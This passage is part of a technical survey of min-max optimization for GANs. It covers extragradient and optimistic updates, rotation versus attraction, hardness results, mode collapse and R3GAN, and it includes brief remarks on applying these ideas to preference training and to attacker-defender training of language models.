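Solving for the old point gives $x_k = x_{k+1} + \eta y_{k+1}$ and $y_k = y_{k+1} - \eta x_{k+1}$, so the old squared distance is $1+\eta^2$ times the new one. The distance now shrinks to about 0.995 of its previous value at each step. This is the proximal point method. The new point appears on both sides of the update, so with neural networks every step would require solving a huge system of equations.

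Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, showed that two practical methods approximate it. The extragradient method takes a trial step to $\tilde x = x_k - \eta y_k$ and $\tilde y = y_k + \eta x_k$, computes the gradients there, and uses them to step from the original point:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta\tilde y = (1-\eta^2)x_k - \eta y_k, \qquad y_{k+1} = y_k + \eta\tilde x = (1-\eta^2)y_k + \eta x_k$$

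Each step multiplies the squared distance by $(1-\eta^2)^2 + \eta^2 = 1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$. At $\eta = 0.1$ this factor is 0.9901, or about 0.995 for the distance itself, but every step requires a second gradient computation.

The optimistic update replaces the second gradient with a guess. If $g_k$ is a player's gradient at step $k$, the guess is that it will change next time by as much as it did last time, so $g_{k+1} \approx g_k + (g_k - g_{k-1}) = 2g_k - g_{k-1}$. In the bilinear game this gives

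$$x_{k+1} = x_k - 2\eta y_k + \eta y_{k-1}, \qquad y_{k+1} = y_k + 2\eta x_k - \eta x_{k-1}$$

Each step now depends on two earlier points, so comparing one squared distance with the next is no longer enough. It helps to combine the players into one complex number, $z = x + iy$, whose absolute value is the distance from the equilibrium. The update becomes $z_{k+1} = (1+2i\eta)z_k - i\eta z_{k-1}$. Trying $z_k = \mu^k$ leads to

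$$\mu^2 - (1+2i\eta)\mu + i\eta = 0, \qquad \mu = \frac{1 + 2i\eta \pm \sqrt{1-4\eta^2}}{2}$$

For $\eta$ below one half, the larger root satisfies $|\mu|^2 = (1+\sqrt{1-4\eta^2})/2$. At $\eta = 0.1$, $|\mu|^2$ is about 0.9899, so the distance is again multiplied by about 0.995 at each step. The smaller root has absolute value about 0.1, so its contribution becomes negligible within a few steps. *Interaction Matters* (2018) derives the same expression with matrices in place of numbers.

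Both methods work because the gradient rotates with the players, so its change from one step to the next points toward the center. A plain step moves the players outward by about $\eta^2/2$ of their distance from the center, and adding the change in gradient pulls them inward by about $\eta^2$, which leaves a net inward drift of about $\eta^2/2$. Mokhtari and colleagues proved that, for both methods, the number of steps needed to reach accuracy $\epsilon$ grows only as $\kappa\log(1/\epsilon)$. In a bilinear game, $\kappa$ measures how much the fastest and slowest rotations differ in speed.

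### Averages and last iterates

An older remedy is to keep the plain updates and average the points they visit. Alternating updates never settle, but the rule for $x$ is $x_{t+1} - x_t = -\eta y_t$, and adding it up over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} y_t = \frac{x_0 - x_T}{\eta T}$$

The numerator stays bounded because the iterates stay on a closed curve, so the average of $y$ shrinks toward zero as $1/T$. The average of $x$ does the same. Starting from $x = 1$, $y = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$, both averages are within about 0.02 of zero after 1,000 steps, while the last iterate is still about 1 away from the origin.

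Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) proved this in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* and also showed where it fails. Simultaneous updates with a fixed step size obey a similar formula, but the numerator grows exponentially. After 1,000 steps from the same start, the last iterate is about 145 away from the equilibrium and the average is about 1.4 away, which is still farther than the starting point. The classical theorem for simultaneous updates therefore requires confining both players to a bounded region and using a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The averages then come within about $1/\sqrt{T}$ of an equilibrium.

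That theorem covers convex-concave games, in which each player's loss is convex in its own parameters. It relies on the loss at an average of several points being at most the average of their losses (Jensen's inequality). Neural networks don't have this property. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) describes a small GAN that shows the problem. The real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the generator multiplies standard normal noise by a weight $V$, and the discriminator scores a sample $x$ as $Wx^2$. The objective is $W(\sigma^2 - V^2)$. The generators $V = \sigma$ and $V = -\sigma$ both match the data distribution exactly, but their average, $V = 0$, outputs only zeros.

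*Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) concludes that outside the convex setting, the last iterate has to converge, not just the average of the iterates. It proves that a method with an extragradient step achieves this in a somewhat wider class of "coherent" games.

Averaging weights can still help in practice. Gidel and colleagues trained GANs on CIFAR-10 with variants of Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. With the WGAN-GP loss and an extragradient Adam, uniformly averaging the generator's weights over training raised the inception score from 7.90 to 8.47, while an exponential moving average (EMA), which favors recent weights, raised it to 8.13. With a weight-clipped WGAN and ordinary simultaneous Adam, uniform averaging lowered the score from 6.05 to 5.85. A plausible explanation is that averaging works when the weights circle within a region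 small enough for the loss to be roughly convex. Paulus and colleagues also use an EMA in attacker-defender training, which the theorem doesn't cover either.

Averaging behavior is safer than averaging weights. If developers store old versions of a model and pick one at random for each prompt, the expected score is exactly the average of the versions' scores, and this doesn't require convexity. But they have to keep many copies of a large model.

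### Optimism in real GANs

Daskalakis and colleagues proposed the optimistic update for GANs because it makes averaging unnecessary. They proved that in any bilinear game with an equilibrium, the last iterate ends up close to an equilibrium, with an error that shrinks with the square root of the step size. *Interaction Matters* strengthened this result to exponential convergence. Daskalakis and colleagues also simulated a WGAN whose generator only has to find the mean of a normal distribution. Plain training cycled. Momentum, a gradient penalty and extra discriminator steps narrowed the cycle without removing it, while the optimistic update converged.

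"Training GANs with Optimism" used DNA for its first realistic test. The researchers drew 40,000 sequences of six nucleotides from a distribution that gives each of the four DNA letters a set probability at each position. Because they knew this distribution, they could measure a generator's distance from it with KL divergence instead of an indirect quality score. They trained 50 WGANs for each combination of optimizer and learning rate.

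Among models selected by the discriminator's loss on held-out DNA sequences, those trained with the optimistic update reached a lower KL divergence than those trained by gradient descent with momentum or with adaptive step sizes. Among models taken at the end of training, those trained with an optimistic version of Adam did best. The second comparison matters more for the theory because it concerns the last iterate. DNA is a kind of text, but the generator, like the text GAN of Gulrajani and colleagues, produced continuous numbers instead of sampling letters.

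Daskalakis and colleagues found that Optimistic Adam reached higher inception scores than ordinary Adam on CIFAR-10 over 35 runs. Gidel and colleagues found a less consistent benefit. With the WGAN-GP loss, Optimistic Adam scored 7.98 and simultaneous Adam scored 7.51, but with the clipped WGAN, Optimistic Adam scored lower, at 5.74 against 6.05. Their extragradient Adam beat simultaneous Adam in both cases.

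In both of Daskalakis and colleagues' experiments, the optimistic method worked better with one discriminator step per generator step than with five. This fits the derivation, because the update predicts the next gradient from the last two, and the prediction is less accurate when the opponent takes five steps in between. The same would apply if an attacker trained for many steps between defender updates.

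Gradient noise is a further difficulty for language models. If each gradient estimate carries independent noise, $2g_k - g_{k-1}$ has five times the variance of $g_k$, although part of the extra noise cancels at the next step. In the toy WGAN, the optimistic update worked with noisy gradients as long as the batches were reasonably large. Policy gradients are noisier than gradients through a discriminator because they are estimated from a limited number of sampled outputs and their scores.

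### Attraction and rotation

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, gave a general account of why some games circle and others settle. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the field that moves the parameters, as in the Dirac-GAN. Any square matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

$$J = S + R, \qquad S = \tfrac12(J + J^{\mathsf T}), \qquad R = \tfrac12(J - J^{\mathsf T})$$

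Near an equilibrium at the origin, the parameters $z$ move as $dz/dt = Jz$. Half the squared distance then changes at the rate $z^{\mathsf T}Jz = z^{\mathsf T}Sz$, because $z^{\mathsf T}Rz$ is always zero. So $S$ moves the parameters inward or outward, and $R$ only turns them. For the Dirac-GAN with a gradient penalty,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & -\gamma \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -\gamma \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

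so the penalty supplies all of the attraction and the game supplies all of the rotation.

If $R$ is zero everywhere, the players are in effect descending a single shared function, and gradient descent works as usual. Balduzzi and colleagues call the opposite case, where $S$ is zero everywhere, a Hamiltonian game, after the equations of classical mechanics. Such a game conserves half the squared length of the gradient, which for $xy$ is $\frac12(x^2+y^2)$, much as a planet orbiting without friction conserves energy.

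Zero-sum games and Hamiltonian games are different classes, although they coincide for unconstrained bilinear payoffs. The losses $x^2+y^2$ and $-(x^2+y^2)$ sum to zero, but each player's gradient depends only on that player's own variable, so the players do not rotate around each other's moves. With the losses $x(y-b)$ and $-(x-a)y$, the players circle the point $(a,b)$ forever, even though the losses do not sum to zero.

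This weakens the objection that GAN theory can't apply to attacker-defender training because that training is not zero-sum. A bonus for coherent prompts depends only on the attacker, and a reward for answering a fixed set of harmless requests depends only on the defender. Such terms add to $S$ and leave $R$ unchanged. They may damp the rotation or move the equilibrium, but they don't remove the interaction that causes the rotation.

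Rotation also limits the learning rate when there is some attraction. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, derived the limit for an eigenvalue $\lambda$ with negative real part:

$$\eta < \frac{2\,|\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda|}{|\lambda|^2}$$

Balduzzi and colleagues tested a game with eigenvalues $-1 \pm 10i$, for which gradient descent converges only at learning rates below about 0.02. It converged very slowly at 0.01 and diverged at 0.032. Without the rotation, it would have converged at any rate below 2.

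Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger's remedy, consensus optimization, adds the penalty $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|v\|^2$ to both players' losses, where $v$ is their joint gradient. In the bilinear game, this adds a pull of $-\gamma(x,y)$ directly toward the equilibrium. With $\gamma = \eta$, the method is identical to the extragradient method. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 0.906 per step, far faster than with $\gamma = \eta$.

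The penalty can also draw players to maxima, because gradients vanish there as well as at minima. If two players share the loss $-\frac{\kappa}{2}(x^2+y^2)$, consensus optimization leads them to its maximum when $\gamma$ exceeds $1/\kappa$. Balduzzi and colleagues' alternative, symplectic gradient adjustment, builds its correction from $R$ alone, so it doesn't change the updates in games without rotation. On a toy distribution with 16 clusters, it learned all of them, while simultaneous gradient descent dropped some and later moved from one to another. Strong rotation can still lead this method to an unstable point, so it needs a rule for choosing the sign of the correction.

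Both corrections require second derivatives. Consensus optimization also needs the squared length of a gradient, and noise in the gradient estimate inflates this value. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger note that this bias falls as batches grow, but it could be large with policy gradients.

Momentum normally adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to the current one. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, made $\beta$ negative, so that it acts like friction. On bilinear games, this method converges only with alternating updates. With simultaneous updates, training did not converge for any momentum value in their analysis, whether positive, zero or negative.

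Mokhtari and colleagues describe the optimistic correction as a negative-momentum term, but it uses the change in the gradient and so points toward the center. Ordinary momentum follows the change in position, which is along the circle, so to a first approximation it only alters the speed of rotation.

| Method on $\min_x\max_y xy$ | Change in distance per step, $\eta = 0.1$ | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
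| Simultaneous descent-ascent | × 1.005 | None |
| Alternating descent-ascent | × 1 over a full turn | None |
| Alternating, with momentum −0.5 for one player | × 0.999 | Memory for the last step |
| Extragradient | × 0.995 | A second gradient |
| Optimistic update | × 0.995 | Memory for the last gradient |
| Consensus optimization, $\gamma = 1$ | × 0.906 | Second derivatives |

Negative momentum for the discriminator generally improved samples in Gidel and colleagues' image GANs, which used the saturating loss. Zhang (2020), in *On the Suboptimality of Negative Momentum for Minimax Optimization*, extended the theory to games with attraction for both players. In these games, negative momentum speeds up local convergence, but not to the best possible rate.

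### What no update rule can guarantee

These results cover games that are bilinear or convex-concave, or the neighborhood of a well-behaved equilibrium, and much less is guaranteed elsewhere. In *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) analyzed a broad class of current methods and found that they can converge to spurious attractors, such as closed loops, that contain no stationary point. Training that enters such an attractor stays there with arbitrarily high probability. Their examples have only two parameters and are almost bilinear, so even a small departure from the game above can cause this failure.

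*On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (2020) shows that training may fail to converge even when a game has a good equilibrium. It constructs a two-parameter game whose only critical point is a strict minimum of each player's own loss. The losses grow without limit as the parameters move far away, so the parameters can't escape to infinity. Near the critical point, attraction is as strong as rotation, and training converges. But the region where this holds can be made arbitrarily small, and training that starts outside it may circle without ever entering.

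Complexity theory suggests that no algorithm can solve the problem efficiently in every case. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) studied approximate local equilibria, points from which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving at most $\delta$. For smooth objectives on a bounded region and small enough $\delta$, such a point always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which no fast general algorithm is known. The most famous of these problems is finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game.

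The 2020 proof relied on coupled constraints, where one player's choice restricts what the other may choose. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that these constraints alone can make the problem hard. If the two players face different coupled constraints, the problem is PPAD-hard even for a bilinear payoff.

GANs and attacker-defender training don't have coupled constraints, since one network's weights don't limit the other's. It was unclear whether the hardness applied to them until *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proved PPAD-hardness even when each parameter ranges independently from 0 to 1. Finding a point where ordinary gradient descent stops belongs to CLS, a smaller class inside PPAD. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) showed that finding such a point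 for descent-ascent is at least that hard, even with one parameter per player. With only two parameters, a grid search will find a rough answer, so the difficulty is in reaching high precision. These are all worst-case results and leave open whether the games that arise in practice are hard.

*GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) gives theoretical and numerical examples of GAN games with no Nash equilibrium, not even a local one, and proposes the proximal equilibrium as a substitute. Under this definition, the generator moves first, and the discriminator may then improve its parameters within a limited distance before the generator's options are compared. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) describes how the proximal equilibrium ranges from a Nash equilibrium, when the discriminator can't move, to a Stackelberg equilibrium, when it can move freely.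 In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy and the other gives its best response. A released language model is in the first mover's position, because attackers can study it and adapt. The Stackelberg equilibrium, with the defender moving first, therefore describes deployment better than the Nash equilibrium.

GANs that work well may not be at a Nash equilibrium. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) introduced the path-angle, which tracks the angle between the gradient field and a straight path through parameter space. This angle reveals attraction and rotation near a stationary point. Path-angle measurements on GANs trained on real data gave evidence that existing methods do not converge to local Nash equilibria.

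The split into $S$ and $R$ explains how training can be stable at such a point. Take

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -2 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the discriminator frozen, the positive entry 0.5 would push the generator away from this point, so the generator can still improve and the point is not a Nash equilibrium. But when both players train, the rotation keeps transferring the generator's movement to the discriminator, whose entry of $-1$ damps it more strongly than the 0.5 amplifies it. The eigenvalues are about $-0.25 \pm 1.85i$, so training converges.

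Liu and colleagues proved that the defender is safe at a Nash equilibrium, but losses can stop changing before training reaches one. A direct test is to freeze the defender, keep training the attacker, and see whether the attacker improves.

### Preference games between language models

Optimism and mirror descent reached language models through preference training, in which people or a model compare two responses to the same prompt. The usual approach assigns each response a score and assumes that higher-scoring responses tend to win. That rules out circular preferences, where A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) drops the assumption and treats training as a game between two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$:

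$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y \succ y')$$

Here $P(y \succ y')$ is the probability that response $y$ is preferred to $y'$. The solution is a Nash policy, which wins at least half the time against any other policy. With the circular preferences above, if the preferred response wins with the same probability in each pairing, the Nash policy gives A, B and C a probability of one third each.

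The payoff is bilinear in the probabilities, so the theory of this section applies if a policy is tabular, meaning that it stores a separate probability for every possible response. Mirror descent is the form of gradient descent suited to such tables. It multiplies each probability by a factor that depends on the payoff and then rescales them to sum to one. If $w_k(y)$ is the win rate of response $y$ against the opponent at step $k$, the simplest optimistic version is

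$$\pi_{k+1}(y) \propto \pi_k(y)\exp\!\big(\eta\,[2w_k(y) - w_{k-1}(y)]\big)$$

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the KL-penalized version of the game to 2024 work by Munos and colleagues, among others. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, improves the policy at each step against a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. They proved that, for tabular policies, the last iterate converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game. They had no such proof for neural language models, but tested a policy-gradient version on text summarization. The penalty damps the rotation but moves the equilibrium, as a pull toward the starting slope did in the Dirac-GAN.

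The 2025 paper's method, Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization, adds the optimistic prediction to self-play. In tabular games, optimistic mirror descent brings the average policy within about $1/T$ of equilibrium after $T$ steps, compared with $1/\sqrt{T}$ for plain mirror descent. Even for ten-token responses, a table would need about $10^{47}$ entries with a vocabulary of 50,000. A language model has far fewer weights, and each update changes the probabilities of many responses at once, so the evidence that the method works for language models comes from benchmark comparisons with other preference-training algorithms.

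Attacker-defender training has the same structure when it is zero-sum and the judge is fixed. If the attacker writes prompt $p$ with probability $a(p)$ and the defender gives response $r$ with probability $d(r\,|\,p)$, the expected score is $\sum_{p,r} a(p)\,d(r\,|\,p)\,R(p,r)$, which is also bilinear. The tabular guarantees would therefore carry over, with the same limitation that they may not hold for neural networks.

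Sampling widens that gap, because the tabular updates use the win rate of every response, while a language model learns only about the responses it samples. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* points out that, under a weak KL penalty, a common method of online preference training can take exponentially many rounds to find a good response that the reference model almost never gives. An attacker that samples its own prompts may likewise never find an attack that its starting model is very unlikely to write, in which case the defender gets no training against it.

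## Mode collapse, from eight Gaussians to R3GAN

A mode is a cluster in the data, such as all the images of the digit 7. In mode collapse, a GAN's generator produces samples from only a few of the modes it should cover. It may have produced every kind of sample earlier in training and then stopped producing most of them, whereas an attacker may never find some kinds of attack.

### Chasing one cluster at a time

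Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a small GAN on points from eight narrow normal distributions (Gaussians) arranged in a ring. The generator never covered the ring. It put nearly all its samples on one cluster, then moved to another, and never settled. The cycle follows from each network's best response to the other:

1. Suppose all generated samples lie on cluster A, where only an eighth of the data lie. The best discriminator returns $\frac{1/8}{1/8+1} = 1/9$ there and 1 at the other seven clusters.
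2. The generator's gradient treats this discriminator as fixed. Nothing rewards spreading out, so the samples can all move to the same new cluster, B.
3. The discriminator catches up. It now returns 1/9 at B and 1 at A.
4. The generator leaves B, and A is as attractive as any other cluster again.

Goodfellow relates this to the order of the minimum and the maximum in the GAN objective. In $\min_G \max_D V$, the discriminator gives its best response to each generator before the generators are compared. If a generator covers $k$ of the eight clusters evenly, the objective is then

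$$V_k = \frac{k}{8}\log\frac{k}{k+8} + \log\frac{8}{k+8}$$

This is −0.39 for one cluster, −0.95 for four and −1.39 for all eight, so every additional cluster helps the generator. In $\max_D \min_G V$, the discriminator moves first. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) proves that the generator's best response is then to send every noise vector to the point where the discriminator's output is highest.

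If the discriminator can be any function, min-max and max-min give the same value, $-\log 4$, but only min-max penalizes collapse. In max-min the discriminator is chosen first, and its best choice is to return one half everywhere. Against that discriminator, a generator with a single output scores as well as one that reproduces the data. Gradient training doesn't enforce either order. Goodfellow observes that people hope it will behave like min-max, but that it often behaves like max-min. He doubts that the Jensen-Shannon divergence causes collapse, because GANs built on other divergences collapse too.

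### Three failures with one name

Researchers use "mode collapse" for at least three failures. In one, the generator settles with some modes missing. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model trained on animal pictures, including lizards, that never draws a lizard.

On the ring, by contrast, the generator rotates among modes. It leaves out most of them at any moment but may visit them all in time. Sampling from randomly chosen stored versions of the generator would therefore roughly cover the ring, but it can't produce a mode that every version lacks.

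A generator can also cover every mode but still lose variety within each one, for example by drawing the same dog from several angles. Metz and colleagues tested for this separately with handwritten digits in random colors, comparing the range of colors in the real and generated images.

Damping the rotation doesn't guarantee that the generator covers every mode. Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) point out in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* that training can circle a bad solution as easily as a good one. It can also converge to a bad one.

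### Counting modes

Looking at samples is a poor test for mode collapse. Metz and colleagues saw no obvious difference between CIFAR-10 images from an ordinary GAN and from three versions of their own method. They searched for the noise vector that brought each generator closest to a given training image. The strongest version of their method came closest for 61% of the images, and the ordinary GAN for less than 1%.

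Stacked MNIST lets researchers count the modes a generator covers. Each image combines three random digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, as its red, green and blue channels. This gives 1,000 equally likely combinations, and each counts as a mode. After training, researchers draw about 26,000 samples from the generator, and a separate classifier identifies the digit in each channel. A mode is covered if at least one sample shows it.

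This rule is lenient, because a generator that put 90% of its samples on one combination and spread the rest evenly would still cover about 920 modes. Researchers therefore also report the KL divergence between the distribution of generated combinations and an even distribution, which would be about 5.9 for that generator and 0 for a perfect one. Neither the mode count nor the KL divergence measures variety within a mode.

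Mode counts from different experiments are hard to compare because they depend on network size. Metz and colleagues found that reasonably large networks covered all 1,000 modes without any remedy, so they had to use small networks to see a remedy make a difference.

### Making collapse costly

Metz and colleagues' remedy, unrolling, lets the generator take the discriminator's reply into account. Before each generator update, the program simulates $K$ discriminator steps, which change the discriminator's parameters from $\psi$ to $\psi_K$. The generator then lowers $V(\theta, \psi_K)$, whose gradient has two terms:

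$$\frac{dV(\theta,\psi_K)}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial V}{\partial \psi_K}\,\frac{d\psi_K}{d\theta}$$

Ordinary training uses only the first. The second measures how the discriminator would react to a change in the generator, so including it discourages the generator from concentrating its samples on one cluster. Taking more real discriminator steps per round does not have this effect, because the generator's update still leaves out that reaction.

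Unrolling also damps rotation, as in the bilinear game $xy$. After $K$ simulated steps of size $\eta$, $y$ becomes $y + K\eta x$, so the player controlling $x$ lowers $xy + K\eta x^2$. The gradient with respect to $x$ is $y + 2K\eta x$, and the $2K\eta x$ term pulls $x$ directly toward 0. A gradient penalty pulls the discriminator's parameter toward 0 in the same way.

With ten simulated steps, the generator quickly spread over the whole ring and converged. On Stacked MNIST, with a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, ten steps increased the number of modes the generator produced from 31 to 327. With a discriminator half the generator's size, ten steps increased the number from 628 to 817, although a single step lowered it to 524. One step also made the digits' colors less varied, which Metz and colleagues suspect was due to oscillation. The computation needed for each update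 grows in proportion to $K$. Applying the method to an attacker would be even harder, because the defender's updates depend on the attacker's parameters only through sampled tokens, so the second term has no direct derivative.

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, blame collapse on a discriminator that judges each sample alone. Its gradient points in similar directions for similar samples, so they all race toward one point and nothing pushes them apart. Their remedy, minibatch discrimination, lets the discriminator compare the samples in a batch. A learned transformation turns each sample $x_i$ into several rows of numbers $M_{i,b}$, and the closeness of two samples in row $b$ is

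$$c_b(x_i,x_j) = \exp\left(-\|M_{i,b}-M_{j,b}\|_1\right)$$

This closeness is 1 when the rows are identical and near 0 when they differ greatly. The discriminator receives each sample's total closeness to the rest of its batch as an extra input, so it can detect a batch of near copies. The method works better on some data than on others. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it found an average of 23.8 of 25 clusters on a grid but only 4.3 of 8 on a ring, where an ordinary GAN found 6.3.

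Lin and colleagues' own method, packing, is simpler. The discriminator receives $m$ samples at once, either all real or all generated, and assigns one label to the whole set. Only its input layer has to be larger.

Packing works because it penalizes a generator more for missing modes than for weighting them unevenly. Suppose one generator misses two of eight equally common modes and covers the other six evenly, while another covers all eight but gives four of them three times as much weight as the rest. When judging single samples, the best discriminator is right 62.5% of the time against either generator. When judging pairs, it is right 71.9% of the time against the generator with missing modes and 65.6% against the uneven one.

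Packs of two raised the average on the ring from 6.3 clusters to 7.9. On Stacked MNIST they raised the count from 79 modes to 1,000 in every trial, although Huang and colleagues list 992 for the same method. Changing the size of an ordinary discriminator had little effect on the number of clusters found, so the gain doesn't come from extra parameters. In attacker-defender training, a judge that scores one response at a time, like the unpacked discriminator, can't detect that an attacker is repeating itself.

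### Judging samples in pairs

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, changed the question that the discriminator answers. Instead of deciding whether one sample is real, it decides whether a real sample is more realistic than a generated one. If $C$ is the discriminator's raw score, now higher for more realistic samples, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the losses are

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(C(x_{\text{real}}) - C(x_{\text{fake}})\big)\right], \qquad L_G = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(C(x_{\text{fake}}) - C(x_{\text{real}})\big)\right]$$

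One argument for the change is that half the samples in training are fake. If the fakes become more realistic, the discriminator should assign real samples a lower probability of being real, but an ordinary discriminator can classify everything as real. Another argument is that real samples stop contributing to an ordinary discriminator's gradient once it classifies them perfectly, so it may stop learning what real data look like.

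Neither argument is about missing modes. Sun and colleagues supplied that connection with an example of two real points and two generated ones. The table gives the generator's loss against the best discriminator:

| Position of the generated points | Ordinary loss | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither on a real point | 0 | 0 |
| One on a real point, one elsewhere | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Both on the same real point | −0.48 | −0.35 |
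| One on each real point | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Suppose both generated points sit on the same real point. To reach the other real point, one of them has to cross the space in between, which raises the ordinary loss from −0.48 to −0.35. The collapsed state is therefore a local minimum. The paired loss does not rise along this path.

For $n$ distinct real points, Sun and colleagues proved that the ordinary loss has $n^n - n!$ such traps, which is almost ten billion for ten points. The paired loss has none, because from any arrangement some path leads to the correct one without the loss ever rising. The traps don't contradict the original GAN paper's convergence proof, because that proof lets probability shift directly from one place to another, while a real generator has to move its samples through the gap.

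Sun and colleagues also ran experiments, because training doesn't necessarily follow a path that exists. With data in two clusters, the ordinary GAN got stuck at a discriminator loss of about 0.48, and the discriminator returned about 1/3 at one cluster and 1 at the other, as the theory predicts for collapse. The paired version escaped in 800 iterations, about three times faster than the ordinary GAN.

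Results on photographs were less clear. For a plain network on CIFAR-10, pairing lowered the FID (lower is better) from 49.1 to 33.8. When both versions also used spectral normalization, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input, the gap shrank to less than one point. On STL-10, another set of photographs, the plain network did slightly worse with pairing.

### R3GAN

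Huang and colleagues built R3GAN, published in January 2025, to deal with missing modes and instability together. It combines the paired loss with both zero-centred gradient penalties. In the notation of the Dirac-GAN, with the same $f$ and with higher scores again for samples that look generated, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[f\big(D(G(z)) - D(x)\big)\right]$$

The generator lowers $\mathcal{L}$, and the discriminator raises $\mathcal{L} - R_1 - R_2$.

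Pairing removes the traps, but it doesn't stop the parameters from rotating. In the Dirac-GAN the real sample always scores 0, so the paired objective is $f(\psi\theta)$, which differs from the ordinary objective only by a constant. The parameters therefore follow the same circle unless the penalties damp the rotation.

#### The convergence proof

Huang and colleagues adapted Mescheder and colleagues' proof to the paired loss. The assumptions are almost the same, except that the equilibrium discriminator may now have any constant value near the data, instead of 0. The Jacobian at the equilibrium is then

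$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -K^{\mathsf T} \\ K & M \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $K$ describes how changes in the generator affect the discriminator's gradient, and $M$ is the discriminator's own damping:

$$M = f''(0)\,\mathbb{E}\left[(g_x - g_y)(g_x-g_y)^{\mathsf T}\right] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[AA^{\mathsf T}\right]$$

The vector $g_x$ is the derivative of the score $D(x)$ with respect to the discriminator's parameters, and $x$ and $y$ are independent real samples. The matrix $A$ describes how the parameters affect the discriminator's slope at $x$. Since $f''(0)$ is negative, neither part of $M$ can push the parameters away from equilibrium. The assumptions ensure that $M$ damps every parameter change that affects the discriminator and that $K$ responds to every one that affects the generator.

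Let $u$ be the generator's part of an eigenvector of $J$ and $w$ the discriminator's part. The two $K$ terms only rotate, so they drop out of the real part of the eigenvalue $\lambda$:

$$\mathrm{Re}(\lambda)\left(\|u\|^2+\|w\|^2\right) = w^* M w$$

The right side is negative unless $w = 0$. But if $w = 0$, the second row of $J$ gives $Ku = 0$, which the assumptions exclude. So every eigenvalue has a negative real part, and training converges locally. The proof needs only one of the two penalties.

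#### Why it takes both penalties

Practice was different. The runs that diverged with $R_1$ alone, mentioned earlier, were part of this comparison on Stacked MNIST:

| Loss | Modes covered | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Ordinary, $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired, $R_1$ only | Training diverged | – |
| Ordinary, $R_1$ only | Training diverged | – |

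In runs with both penalties, pairing recovered the 307 missing modes. Varying the strength of $R_1$ from 0.1 to 100 didn't fix the runs that used it alone, because $R_1$ does little to limit the slope at generated samples that are still far from the real ones. With both penalties, the slopes at real and generated samples were about equal from early in training. The comparison doesn't include $R_2$ alone, and Huang and colleagues give no error bars because training takes too long to repeat.

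#### Image quality

Once they had a stable loss, Huang and colleagues replaced the network design. They started from StyleGAN2, a widely used image GAN, which reached an FID of 7.52 on 256-pixel photographs of faces after a short training run. Removing its special features raised the FID to 12.46. The new loss lowered it to 11.65, and modern network components lowered it further to 7.05. Most of the improvement came from the architecture, although they argue that the stable loss made the new architecture possible.

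After full training, R3GAN had a lower FID than the diffusion models in the comparison. A diffusion model turns noise into an image through many denoising steps, each of which runs the network at least once, while a GAN runs its generator once.

| Images | R3GAN | Best other GAN without a pretrained classifier | Best diffusion model compared | Network runs per image for that diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
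| Faces, 256 pixels | 2.75 | 3.78 | 4.98 | 200 |
| Faces, 64 pixels | 1.95 | 2.52 | 2.39 | 79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 2.42 | 2.48 | 35 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 2.09 | 4.06 | 2.23 | 79 |

StyleGAN-XL had an even better FID on ImageNet, 1.52, but its discriminator uses a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. FID also relies on such a classifier, so using one in the discriminator can improve the score without improving the images. Huang and colleagues also leave EDM2 out of the comparison, although they consider it the strongest diffusion model of its type.

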